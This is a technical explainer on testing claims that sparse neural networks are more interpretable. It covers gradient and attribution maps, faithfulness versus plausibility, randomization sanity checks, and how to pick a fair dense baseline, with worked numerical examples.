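# How to measure whether sparse neural networks are more interpretable, beyond looking at gradient images

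## What it means to say that a sparse network is more interpretable

In a sparse neural network, most of the connections have the value zero, or most of the units stay inactive on any one input. An ordinary network, with nearly all its connections in use, is called dense. Engineers make networks sparse mainly to save memory and computing time, but many researchers also expect a sparse network to be more interpretable, meaning that a person can more easily find out why it produced a given output. To support this, researchers often mark the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive, and observe that the marks look cleaner when the network is sparse. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with classifiers of traffic signs and concluded that removing connections makes the pictures both easier to understand and truer to the model.

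Whether such a conclusion holds depends on what "sparse" and "interpretable" mean in it. Both words cover several things that can come apart.

### What a gradient image is

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input list holds the brightness of every pixel, and the output list holds a score for each class the network can recognise, such as "stop sign" or "yield sign". Between them are layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and a unit is off when its activation is zero. A weight is the strength of one connection and stays fixed after training, while activations change with the input. The class scores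 are called logits, and a final formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list of derivatives. Each one gives the rate at which the logit changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. A gradient image shows this list as a picture, with bright spots where the derivative is large. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivated it with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the paper used the largest absolute value of the three.

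A network with four inputs and two units is small enough to work through by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
- y = 2·h1 + h2

If the inputs are (1, 2, 0, 1), then h1 is 3, h2 is ReLU(−1) = 0, and the output y is 6. A small increase in x1 or x2 raises h1 by the same amount and y by twice as much. A small change in x3 or x4 leaves the sum inside h2 below zero, so h2 stays at 0 and y does not change. The gradient is therefore (2, 2, 0, 0), which appears in a gradient image as two bright pixels and two black ones.

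This picture leaves out a lot. The first two pixels are equally bright, although x2 contributed four of the six points and x1 only two. The third is black, although increasing x3 from 0 to 2 would switch on h2 and raise y to 7. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at". By definition, though, a bright pixel shows only that a tiny change to that pixel, starting from this exact image, would change the score.

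On photographs, gradient images tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, left open whether the speckle reflects how the network really classifies or comes from meaningless small-scale jumps in the derivative. Several methods modify the plain gradient, and four of them recur in the literature:

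- SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the gradient images of the copies.
- Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline image to the actual one and multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel.
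- Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, throws away negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, which sharpens the picture but means, as its inventors note, that the result is no longer a true gradient.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, takes the coarse grids of activations in a late layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, and adds them up into a blurry heatmap of the regions that favour the class.

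All of these are attribution maps, pictures that assign each pixel a share of responsibility for the output. The gradient image is the simplest kind. The maps differ even on the four-input network. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives (2, 4, 0, 0), which adds up to the output of 6. Its shares always add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline. SmoothGrad also gives x3 and x4 a little weight. If the noise switches h2 on in one copy out of ten, they receive 0.1 and −0.1.

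Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the change in x accounts for the whole increase. But the function is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

### Five uses of the word "sparse"

The commonest route to a sparse model is pruning, which means setting weights of an already trained network to zero. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights. Some methods take out single weights, others whole units or filters. Pruning usually costs accuracy, so finetuning follows: a further round of training in which the removed weights stay at zero and the remaining ones adjust. The amounts differ enormously from study to study. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% and 90% of the weights of a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the same design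 as modern language models. Suwal and colleagues removed between 10% and 20%, which leaves a network that is still mostly dense. (They also tried pruning before any training had taken place.)

Weight-sparse training instead holds most of the weights at zero while the network learns. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, built small language models this way, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The result may resemble a heavily pruned network, but Zhang hypothesises that training under the constraint can organise a computation around few connections, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training had already organised. Nobody has yet settled this by training the same vision transformer both ways.

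Sparsity can also refer to activations. In the four-input network, h2 is off for the input (1, 2, 0, 1) and on for others, though its weights stay the same. A network can therefore have few active units and hardly any zero weights. Mixture-of-experts language models, which Gao and colleagues class as dense, send each piece of text through only a few of their large blocks. A short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes weight and activation sparsity from a third kind, in which most features have no connection to most others. Zero weights produce this third kind automatically if the features are taken to be the network's own units.

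Sparse autoencoders belong here too, although they do not make the model itself sparse. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers attach to a trained model. It learns a long list of features and represents the model's activations at some layer as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept.

A fourth use concerns only the last layer of the network. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) fits a sparse linear layer on top of an ordinary deep network, so that each class score depends on a small number of features. A person can then list the features behind a decision, but the sparse layer doesn't make it any easier to understand how the dense layers below computed them.

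Finally, the picture can be sparse, meaning that a few pixels hold most of the brightness. This is a property of the explanation, not of the model. The usual measure is the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel is equally bright and approaches 1 when a single pixel holds all the brightness. For the four-input network, the gradient image (2, 2, 0, 0) has an index of 0.50 and the Integrated Gradients map (2, 4, 0, 0) has an index of 0.58, so the second picture is sparser even though the network's weights are the same.

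Maps can also look sparser without measuring as sparser. Suwal and colleagues, judging by eye, describe the attribution maps of their pruned networks as sparser and clearer. But when they computed the Gini index, pruning after training had changed it by at most 0.01 in either direction, and pruning before training had in some cases lowered it by more than 0.2. They conclude that the index misses a real improvement, since the maps follow the outlines of objects better. They may be right, but the improvement was not in measured sparsity, and these networks, which were meant to illustrate that sparse weights produce sparse maps, do not show it.

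### Why fewer connections might help

Sparse weights should make a network easier to interpret partly because they leave fewer paths to follow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contrasts dense networks, where each neuron has thousands of connections, with sparse ones, where each has a few dozen. The number of paths multiplies with each layer. If every unit feeds 1,000 others, there are a billion paths from one unit through three layers, compared with 27,000 if every unit feeds 30. That is still too many to read one by one, so this reasoning also assumes that most of them are irrelevant to any particular behaviour.

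The other reason is that one unit in a dense network often responds to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an influential explanation, which is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap. This is called superposition.

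*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which two units represent three colours. Red is the pair of activations (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), which are three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. The first unit reacts to all three colours, so it can't be named after any one of them. The network can still tell the colours apart if only one appears at a time. If all three appear at once, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), which is the same as when no colour is present. Superposition therefore works for features that are rarely present together, and it lets a network represent more features than it has units, but it produces units that a person cannot label.

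Gao and colleagues expect weight-sparse training to make a model less likely to spread one concept over many units, because a unit with few connections can read from and write to only a few places.

The argument is weaker for pruning. Removing individual weights from a trained network changes neither the number of units nor the number of concepts the network has to distinguish, so it doesn't force the units to specialise. Finetuning may or may not make them specialise, so this has to be measured.

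### Plausibility, faithfulness and ablation

A person who prefers one attribution map to another is judging plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

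They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a language model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting the model's mistakes because highlighted content words would go with correct answers, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

Faithful explanations can also look wrong. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients also marked pixels on the leaf. A viewer who expects only the butterfly to be marked would call the leaf pixels noise, but the leaf may well have contributed to the classification. If it did, removing those pixels would make the explanation less faithful.

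Experiments support the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports on image classifiers trained with extra objectives meant to steer the classifiers and their explanations toward the proper evidence. The objectives improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. One of them made the classifier less dependent on a misleading shortcut in the data but also made its explanations less faithful. The study also cautions that a faithful explanation shows what the model relies on, which may not be what it should rely on.

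Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it, and that explanations from such models must pass the same tests as any others. This applies to models with a simple design, such as sparse networks. The tests are indirect, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare an explanation with it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and between models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

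Many of these tests use ablation, which means removing part of an input or network, or holding it constant, to see how the output changes. In the four-input network, setting h1 to zero drops the output from 6 to 0, while setting h2 to zero changes nothing, so for this input the output depends only on h1.

However, zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and later layers may rarely receive it. Mean ablation instead replaces the unit's activation with its average over many inputs. If h2 averages 0.5, mean ablation changes the output from 6 to 6.5, so a unit that was off now appears to matter slightly. Pruning also switches off parts of a network, but its purpose is to make the network smaller rather than to learn about it.

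### Four claims that need different tests

"More interpretable" can mean at least four different claims about a sparse network, and evidence for one does not establish the others. Zhang compared dense and pruned vision transformers on their weights, single units, autoencoder features, decisions and attribution maps, and only the weights were simpler in the pruned models on every measure.

Researchers who show gradient images usually claim that the images mark the pixels that drive the model's decision, and do so better for the sparse model than for the dense one. This is a claim about faithfulness, which a randomization check or a deletion curve can help test. A randomization check scrambles the learned weights or the training labels, which should change any explanation that reflects what the network learned. A deletion curve tracks the model's confidence as pixels are removed in the order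 the gradient image ranks them. A stricter test adds a feature to the images that the model must use, so that the correct explanation is known in advance.

A separate claim is that single units in a sparse network are easier to name. Evidence for this has to come from inside the network, not from attribution maps. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) counts the units that match a concept a person can identify. Other measures score how well a unit's activation separates one class from the rest. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines single weights. A language model writes a short description of when a weight matters, and the description is accepted only if ablating the weight on fresh text has an effect where the description predicts one and little effect elsewhere.

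The claim that a decision uses fewer parts is about circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that reproduces one behaviour when everything else is ablated. The test is to find the smallest such set in the sparse model and in a dense one and compare their sizes. The result depends heavily on whether the parts counted are connections, as in Gao and colleagues' work, or units, as in Zhang's. Pruning deletes connections throughout the network, so a circuit in a pruned network will contain fewer of them even if the decision involves as many units as before.

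In the sense closest to everyday use, a sparse network is more interpretable if people understand it better, and only studies with people can test this. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and tries to predict the model's output. Other studies set a practical task. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, asked whether attribution maps help untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both make the same predictions. Good performance shows that an explanation is useful for the task, but not that it is faithful, since the users of Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlighter would also perform well.

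## Why a clean gradient image is weak evidence, and how to check it by randomization

A cleaner gradient image is weak evidence that a sparse model relies on fewer and more sensible pixels than a dense one. The image can look cleaner for several other reasons, none of which requires the model's decisions to have become simpler.

### Edges appear without any learning

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model and no training data, so its output cannot explain a classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared such output with an image classifier's attribution maps (also called saliency maps), and several of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector would draw much the same outline of a bird as one of these maps, so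 seeing that outline in a map is weak evidence that the model recognised the bird by its shape.

Edges can show up even in the gradient image of an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why for a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across the image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the image is a row of eight pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and each unit computes ReLU(2 × this pixel − next pixel), with arbitrary weights 2 and −1. Every unit is on except the one at the step, where the sum is 2 − 5 = −3. Each pixel away from the ends feeds two units, once with weight 2 and once with weight −1, so its derivative is 1 if both are on. Next to the step, only one of the two is on. The derivatives of the six inner pixels are therefore 1, 1, −1, 2, 1, 1, and the edge stands out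 even though the weights are untrained.

It is less certain whether the same thing happens in deep networks. In NIPS's published reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), one referee objected that a one-layer convolutional network really is a kind of edge detector, so edges may be the correct explanation of it. The objection is fair. A map that looks like an outline may be correct, but the resemblance is no evidence that it is.

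### Part of a logit may have no effect on the classification

A gradient image usually shows the gradient of a logit, and the classifier's probabilities do not determine the logits. The formula that turns logits into probabilities is called softmax. If f_i(x) is the logit of class i for image x, the probability of that class is

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_C))

where C is the number of classes. Now add the same function g(x) to every logit. Because exp(f_i + g) = exp(f_i) · exp(g), the factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. All the probabilities stay the same for every possible image. The gradient of the logit, however, changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g, where ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to the pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for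 Model Interpretability*, concluded from this that the gradient of a single logit means nothing on its own, since g can be any function at all.

The four-input network from the previous section outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 0, 1). Suppose this output is the logit of class A, and class B has a constant logit of 4. The probability of A is then about 0.88, and the gradient image for A is (2, 2, 0, 0). Adding 5·x3 to both logits changes no probability for any input, but the gradient image becomes (2, 2, 5, 0), and its brightest pixel has no influence on the classification at this point. Subtracting 2·x1 from both original logits also leaves every probability unchanged, but gives the image (0, 2, 0, 0). This looks cleaner than the original but is just as misleading as the previous image, because x1 still affects the classification.

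*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier. Altering the logits in this way strongly distorted the Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the probabilities.

Two models that classify alike may differ in g, even though nobody would normally add such a function on purpose, because the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities and so does little to control g. Pruning and finetuning could also change g. One precaution is to use the gradient of the difference between two logits, where g cancels. In the example, the gradient of A's logit minus B's is (2, 2, 0, 0) before and after either change.

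The gradient of the training loss is also unaffected by g, but small ripples in the loss can change it a lot. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a ripple of height ε and frequency m changes the loss by at most ε and each derivative by up to ε·m. A ripple with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 would not noticeably affect the model's performance but could shift a derivative by 10.

They also showed that training can make gradient images cleaner or noisier with moderate effects on accuracy. With ordinary training, an 18-layer network reached 78.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A penalty on large gradients gave much clearer images at 76.6%, and an objective designed to do the opposite gave the noisiest images at 74.9%. The clearer images were better at finding pixels that the model could do without, but they were also better at finding such pixels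 for the ordinary network than that network's own gradient images were. The clearer images may therefore reflect the photographs, which all the models had in common, more than any one model's way of classifying them.

### The procedure can clean up the picture

Software computes a gradient by running the network forward and then working back from the logit to the pixels. At each ReLU on the way back, it keeps the value if the unit was active and sets it to zero otherwise. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) changed only the backward pass, replacing this on-off rule with a gradual one so that a unit just below its threshold still passes back a fraction of the value. They call the result a soft pullback.

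In the four-input network, the sum inside h2 is −1, so the ordinary gradient is zero for x3 and x4. If the fraction of the gradient that h2 passes on follows the cumulative normal distribution, with the softening temperature of 0.6 that the study used for ReLU, that fraction is about 5%. The gradient image then changes from (2, 2, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0.05, −0.05).

Here the change only adds a faint trace. In a deep network the effect is much larger, because hard switching at thousands of units breaks up patterns that belong together. The pictures of ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, became sharper and more coherent, although the network's weights, activations and outputs were unchanged. A localisation score, which measures how much of a map falls on the right object in a mosaic of photographs, rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

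The sharper pictures may well be better explanations. Replacing gradients with pullbacks improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons, worsened them in seven and had an unclear effect in the other seven, across three networks and five measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. But if sharpness can change while the network stays the same, it isn't a property of the network.

Averaging has a similar effect. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that SmoothGrad approximates the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function, and that the width of the added noise controls the amount of blur. So a SmoothGrad picture describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. Researchers comparing a sparse model with a dense one should use the same backward rule, noise and number of samples for both, and choose these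 settings before looking at the pictures.

### Sparse wiring can blacken pixels before training

The remaining cause is specific to models with sparse weights. Suppose an image has 16 pixels, and a network has a single hidden layer with three active units, each connected to two pixels. Then at most six pixels can have a nonzero gradient, and fewer if two units share a pixel. The other ten or more have zero gradient and appear black. This is true for any values of the weights, so it doesn't depend on training. In a dense network with three active units, each unit is connected to all 16 pixels, and random weights will normally give every pixel some brightness.

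Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, state the general rule that if the lower layers of a network do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a value near zero.

The black pixels are correct, since the network does ignore them. But they show only where the connections are, not what the network has learned to do with them. The sparse untrained network would have a cleaner image than the dense one, even though neither could classify anything.

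This effect weakens quickly with depth. If the 16-pixel network has a second sparse layer, three active units at the top can reach up to 12 pixels. With a third layer the limit is 24, more than the image contains. A standard 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If every unit reads 30 others, one unit can reach up to 27,000 pixels through three layers and 810,000 through four. These are upper limits because many paths lead to the same pixels, but in most deep networks the wiring will completely disconnect few pixels. Some pixels may still have fewer paths than others and therefore appear dimmer, and how much this matters has to be measured.

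### Measuring cleanness does not measure truth

Researchers who judge such pictures by eye have reached opposite conclusions. Suwal and colleagues described the maps of their lightly pruned networks as clearer. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, found the reverse after much heavier pruning. They repeatedly removed 10% of a bird classifier's remaining weights and finetuned the rest, then compared Grad-CAM pictures. The full network's picture highlighted the body of a rusty blackbird, and the picture from the network with 23% of its weights left also highlighted the background.

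They took this as a possible reason why the pruned network performed worse. But with 28% of the weights left, its accuracy on the 200 bird species had already fallen from 84.8% to 48%. A network that gets about half the birds wrong may be using the background, in which case the messier picture is accurate. The comparison cannot separate the effect of sparsity on the pictures from the effect of poor performance.

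Numbers at least make such comparisons repeatable. The usual one, the Gini index, comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income. If a_1 to a_N are the absolute brightnesses of N pixels, the index is

G = (sum of |a_i − a_j| over all ordered pairs i, j) / (2N × sum of all a_i)

For the picture (1, 1, 1, 1), all the differences are zero, so G = 0. In (0, 0, 0, 4), the bright pixel differs by 4 from each of the other three, and each pair counts twice, so the differences add up to 24. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 4 = 32, which gives G = 0.75. This is the highest possible value for four pixels, since the maximum for N pixels is 1 − 1/N.

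The index does not depend on where the bright pixels are. The picture (4, 0, 0, 0) also has an index of 0.75, as does any other four-pixel picture with a single bright pixel. For the four-input network with the input (1, 2, 0, 1), the picture (0, 0, 0, 4) would mark only x4, to which the output does not respond, yet it scores higher than the true gradient image (2, 2, 0, 0), which has an index of 0.50. Subtracting 2·x1 from both logits also raises the index from 0.50 to 0.75 without changing any classification. If the six connected pixels of the untrained 16-pixel network are equally bright, its picture scores 0.625, while an evenly bright picture from the dense network scores 0.

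### The randomization check, step by step

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the randomization check in two versions, one that scrambles the weights and one that scrambles the training labels.

To scramble the weights:

1. Compute attribution maps of the trained model for a set of test images.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, which produces the logits, with random values, and compute the maps again.
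3. Scramble the layer below as well, and continue down to the pixels until no trained weights remain.
4. At every stage, measure how similar the new maps are to the original ones.

They also scrambled one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

For the label test, a new network of the same design was trained on images with shuffled labels until it matched more than 95% of those labels. It could only memorise them, so it did no better than guessing on new images. If the maps look the same for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, they do not depend on the relation between images and labels.

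They compared maps using three measures. Spearman rank correlation replaces each pixel's value with its rank and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small patches of two maps by their average brightness, their contrast and how much they vary together. The third measure compares the directions in which brightness changes across each map.

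The main test used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient images and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

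In Integrated Gradients maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when computed from absolute values, but with signed values it dropped to about zero almost immediately. So the map had kept the bird's outline but lost the information about which pixels were evidence for the class and which were evidence against it, and a person looking only at the outline would have missed the loss.

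This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel values, so the photograph itself ends up in the map. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test without this multiplication, and the structural similarity after scrambling fell to almost half. For a text classifier, the maps changed readily with or without the multiplication, because each word's score is a sum over many dimensions, and positive and negative values cancel. Results from images therefore may not carry over to language models.

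### How a map can pass or fail for the wrong reason

The 2018 results were influential, and later work has left the basic idea standing while casting doubt on many of the individual verdicts.

Some of the failures came from the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map highlights it, and an untrained network's map may do the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that similar maps in such cases do not count against the method. They designed tasks in which the label depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps of untrained networks covered both photographs, whereas the maps of the trained network covered only the espresso. This held for both plain gradients and Guided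 Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that a check both methods can pass may be too weak to choose between them.

Noise can also produce a pass. SSIM contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and c is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, such uninformative ones get the lowest expected similarity and hence the best result in the check. The speckle in gradient images behaves much like noise, which helps to explain why plain gradients did so well.

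This biases the test against sparse models when their gradient images are smooth and the dense model's are speckled. The speckle alone will make the dense model's maps change more under scrambling, so they will seem to depend more on what the model learned, even if they do not.

Scrambling from the top also removes less than it appears to. The lower layers keep their trained weights, and Binder and colleagues showed that strongly active regions there usually dominate the output, whatever the random weights above them. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing it. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of ResNet-34, the logits for all 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original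 ones. If scrambling changes the model this little, a faithful map should not change much either.

They also found that Guided Backpropagation, despite its failures under scrambling, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients at finding regions that reduce the model's confidence when blurred. They recommend using the check only to test whether scrambling affects a map, not to rank maps by the size of that effect.

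Recent studies that still report the size show why this advice matters. *FedXCrop* (2026) tests a crop disease classifier on 40 images. When the final layer was scrambled, the rank correlation with the original maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. When the whole network was scrambled, it was 0.18 and 0.26. The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. This may be right, but SmoothGrad is designed to remove noise, and a less noisy map should keep a higher correlation while most of the network is intact. With the whole network scrambled, the two methods have similar correlations.

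The result of a randomization test can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) scrambled all the weights of an image classifier with a built-in attribution map, then compared the maps from before and after. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the brightest tenth of the pixels overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Two smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of which pixels they highlight.

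### Revised versions of the check

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revisions to the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One, the smooth version, reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing maps. It also randomizes the layers starting from the input, so that no trained features remain in the early layers. The similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly under this version. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explained some of the apparent differences between methods but not most of them.

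The efficient version does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values in a map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they spread out. The score is the relative increase in entropy once all the weights are random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A positive score means the map became more disordered when the model lost what it had learned, as expected of a faithful map.

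This version might give a sparse model a lower score only because the model's wiring limits the entropy. In the sparse 16-pixel network, at least ten values are exactly zero both before and after scrambling, so the entropy (with natural logarithms) cannot exceed 1.33, compared with a maximum of 2.77 for the dense network.

Adding control comparisons improves the check further. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines models of the Earth's weather and climate systems, scrambles all the weights at once and repeats this with five random draws. It then compares the trained model's map with a scrambled model's map, two scrambled models' maps with each other, and each type of map with the input. Comparing two scrambled models shows how much similarity arises without any learning, and the comparisons with the input show how much of a map is copied from the input.

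Researchers still run the randomization test in widely different ways. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions that scramble the whole network, single layers, or layers in sequence from either end. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambles only the last three fully connected layers of a classifier and treats the result as a supplementary diagnostic, citing the test's known shortcomings.

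### Running the check on a sparse and a dense model

Almost all of this work compares attribution methods on a single model, but studying the effect of sparsity requires applying the same method to two models. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) offers some precedent by running randomization checks on classifiers of different sizes and designs. For sparse models, the main addition is to keep the pattern of connections fixed while randomizing everything else. Filling in the missing connections would make the network dense, and that alone would change the maps.

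For a model with sparse weights, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Record which weights are zero and hold them at zero throughout. Give all the other weights new random values, scaled to the number of connections that each unit has left, because otherwise the signal may fade away from layer to layer. In the dense model, replace all the weights.
2. Scramble the whole network at once, or from the pixels upward, and repeat this with at least five random draws.
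3. Compute the maps of both models for the same images with the same method and settings, preferably on images that contain more than one object.
4. For each model, compare the trained map with the scrambled maps, and the scrambled maps with one another.
5. Train both designs again on shuffled labels, with the sparse wiring still fixed, and compare the maps with those from proper training.

If the activations are sparse rather than the weights, there is no fixed pattern of connections to preserve, so the randomization should instead keep the rule that limits how many units can be active.

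Comparing scrambled maps with one another is essential because fixed wiring makes unrelated maps look alike. Suppose the 16-pixel network is scrambled twice, and the same three units, connected to six different pixels, are active both times. The brightnesses of those six pixels are unrelated between the two maps, but the other ten pixels are black in both. These ties produce an average rank correlation of 0.93 between the absolute values, whereas the average for the dense network would be 0. A correlation of 0.93 between the trained and the scrambled sparse model is therefore what two unrelated maps would give, though without this baseline it would look like a severe failure.

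Leaving out the disconnected pixels solves the problem more directly. The expected correlation over the six connected pixels alone is 0 again. Binder and colleagues similarly suggest measuring change only at pixels the model can respond to.

The scrambled models also show how much of the cleanness comes from the wiring. Suppose the trained sparse model's gradient images have a hypothetical average Gini index of 0.75, and the trained dense model's have 0.60. If the scrambled versions score 0.65 and 0.50, the same gap of 0.15 appears without trained weights, so the wiring is enough to explain it. If both scrambled versions score 0.50, the gap depends on the trained weights.

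Pruning usually removes the smallest trained weights, so the pattern of surviving connections depends on training and may still contain information about the task after the weights are randomized. To test whether this pattern affects the images, a second control uses a network with random weights and randomly placed connections, with the same number of connections in each layer as the pruned model. If its gradient images are as clean as those of the pruned model with randomized weights, their cleanness depends on the number of connections rather than their placement.

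In the label version of the test, a very sparse network may not have the capacity to memorise shuffled labels to 95% accuracy. If so, it is better to stop both models at the same lower training accuracy than to compare a dense model that has memorised its labels with a sparse one that has not.

### What a pass leaves open

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient, and one of the referees of the 2018 paper had already remarked that they can identify bad explanations but not good ones. For example, a method could use the model's weights only to seed a random number generator and draw the resulting noise as its map. Every change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the method would pass the checks even though its maps explain nothing.

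The randomization test would also miss the function g that is common to all logits. If the network computes g with its learned weights, scrambling them changes g and its gradient too. The gradient image then passes the test, even if most of its bright pixels come from g and have no bearing on the classification.

The label version has a similar gap. Another referee pointed out that the features that help a network recognise an image may also help it memorise the image, so a faithful map might change little when the labels are random, and so fail the check.

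If the maps of both the sparse and the dense model pass the randomization check, then neither set merely reflects the photograph's edges or the network's pattern of connections. The sparse model's maps could still be the less accurate of the two, because the check never tests whether changing a pixel changes the trained model's answer.

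## Choosing the dense model to compare with, shown on measures of single neurons

Researchers often study the effect of sparsity by comparing a pruned network with the dense network it came from. But pruning also damages the network, and the finetuning used to repair it would have changed the dense network too. If the pruned network's units are easier or harder to name, the cause could be the missing weights, damage that finetuning did not repair, or the extra training.

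### What has to be equal

The sparse and dense models should be about equally accurate or, if they are language models, have about the same loss, meaning that they predict text about equally well. A network that has lost part of its ability may have simpler units only because it does less. Gao and colleagues found that making their models sparser left them more interpretable but less capable, so they compared sparse and dense language models with similar pretraining loss.

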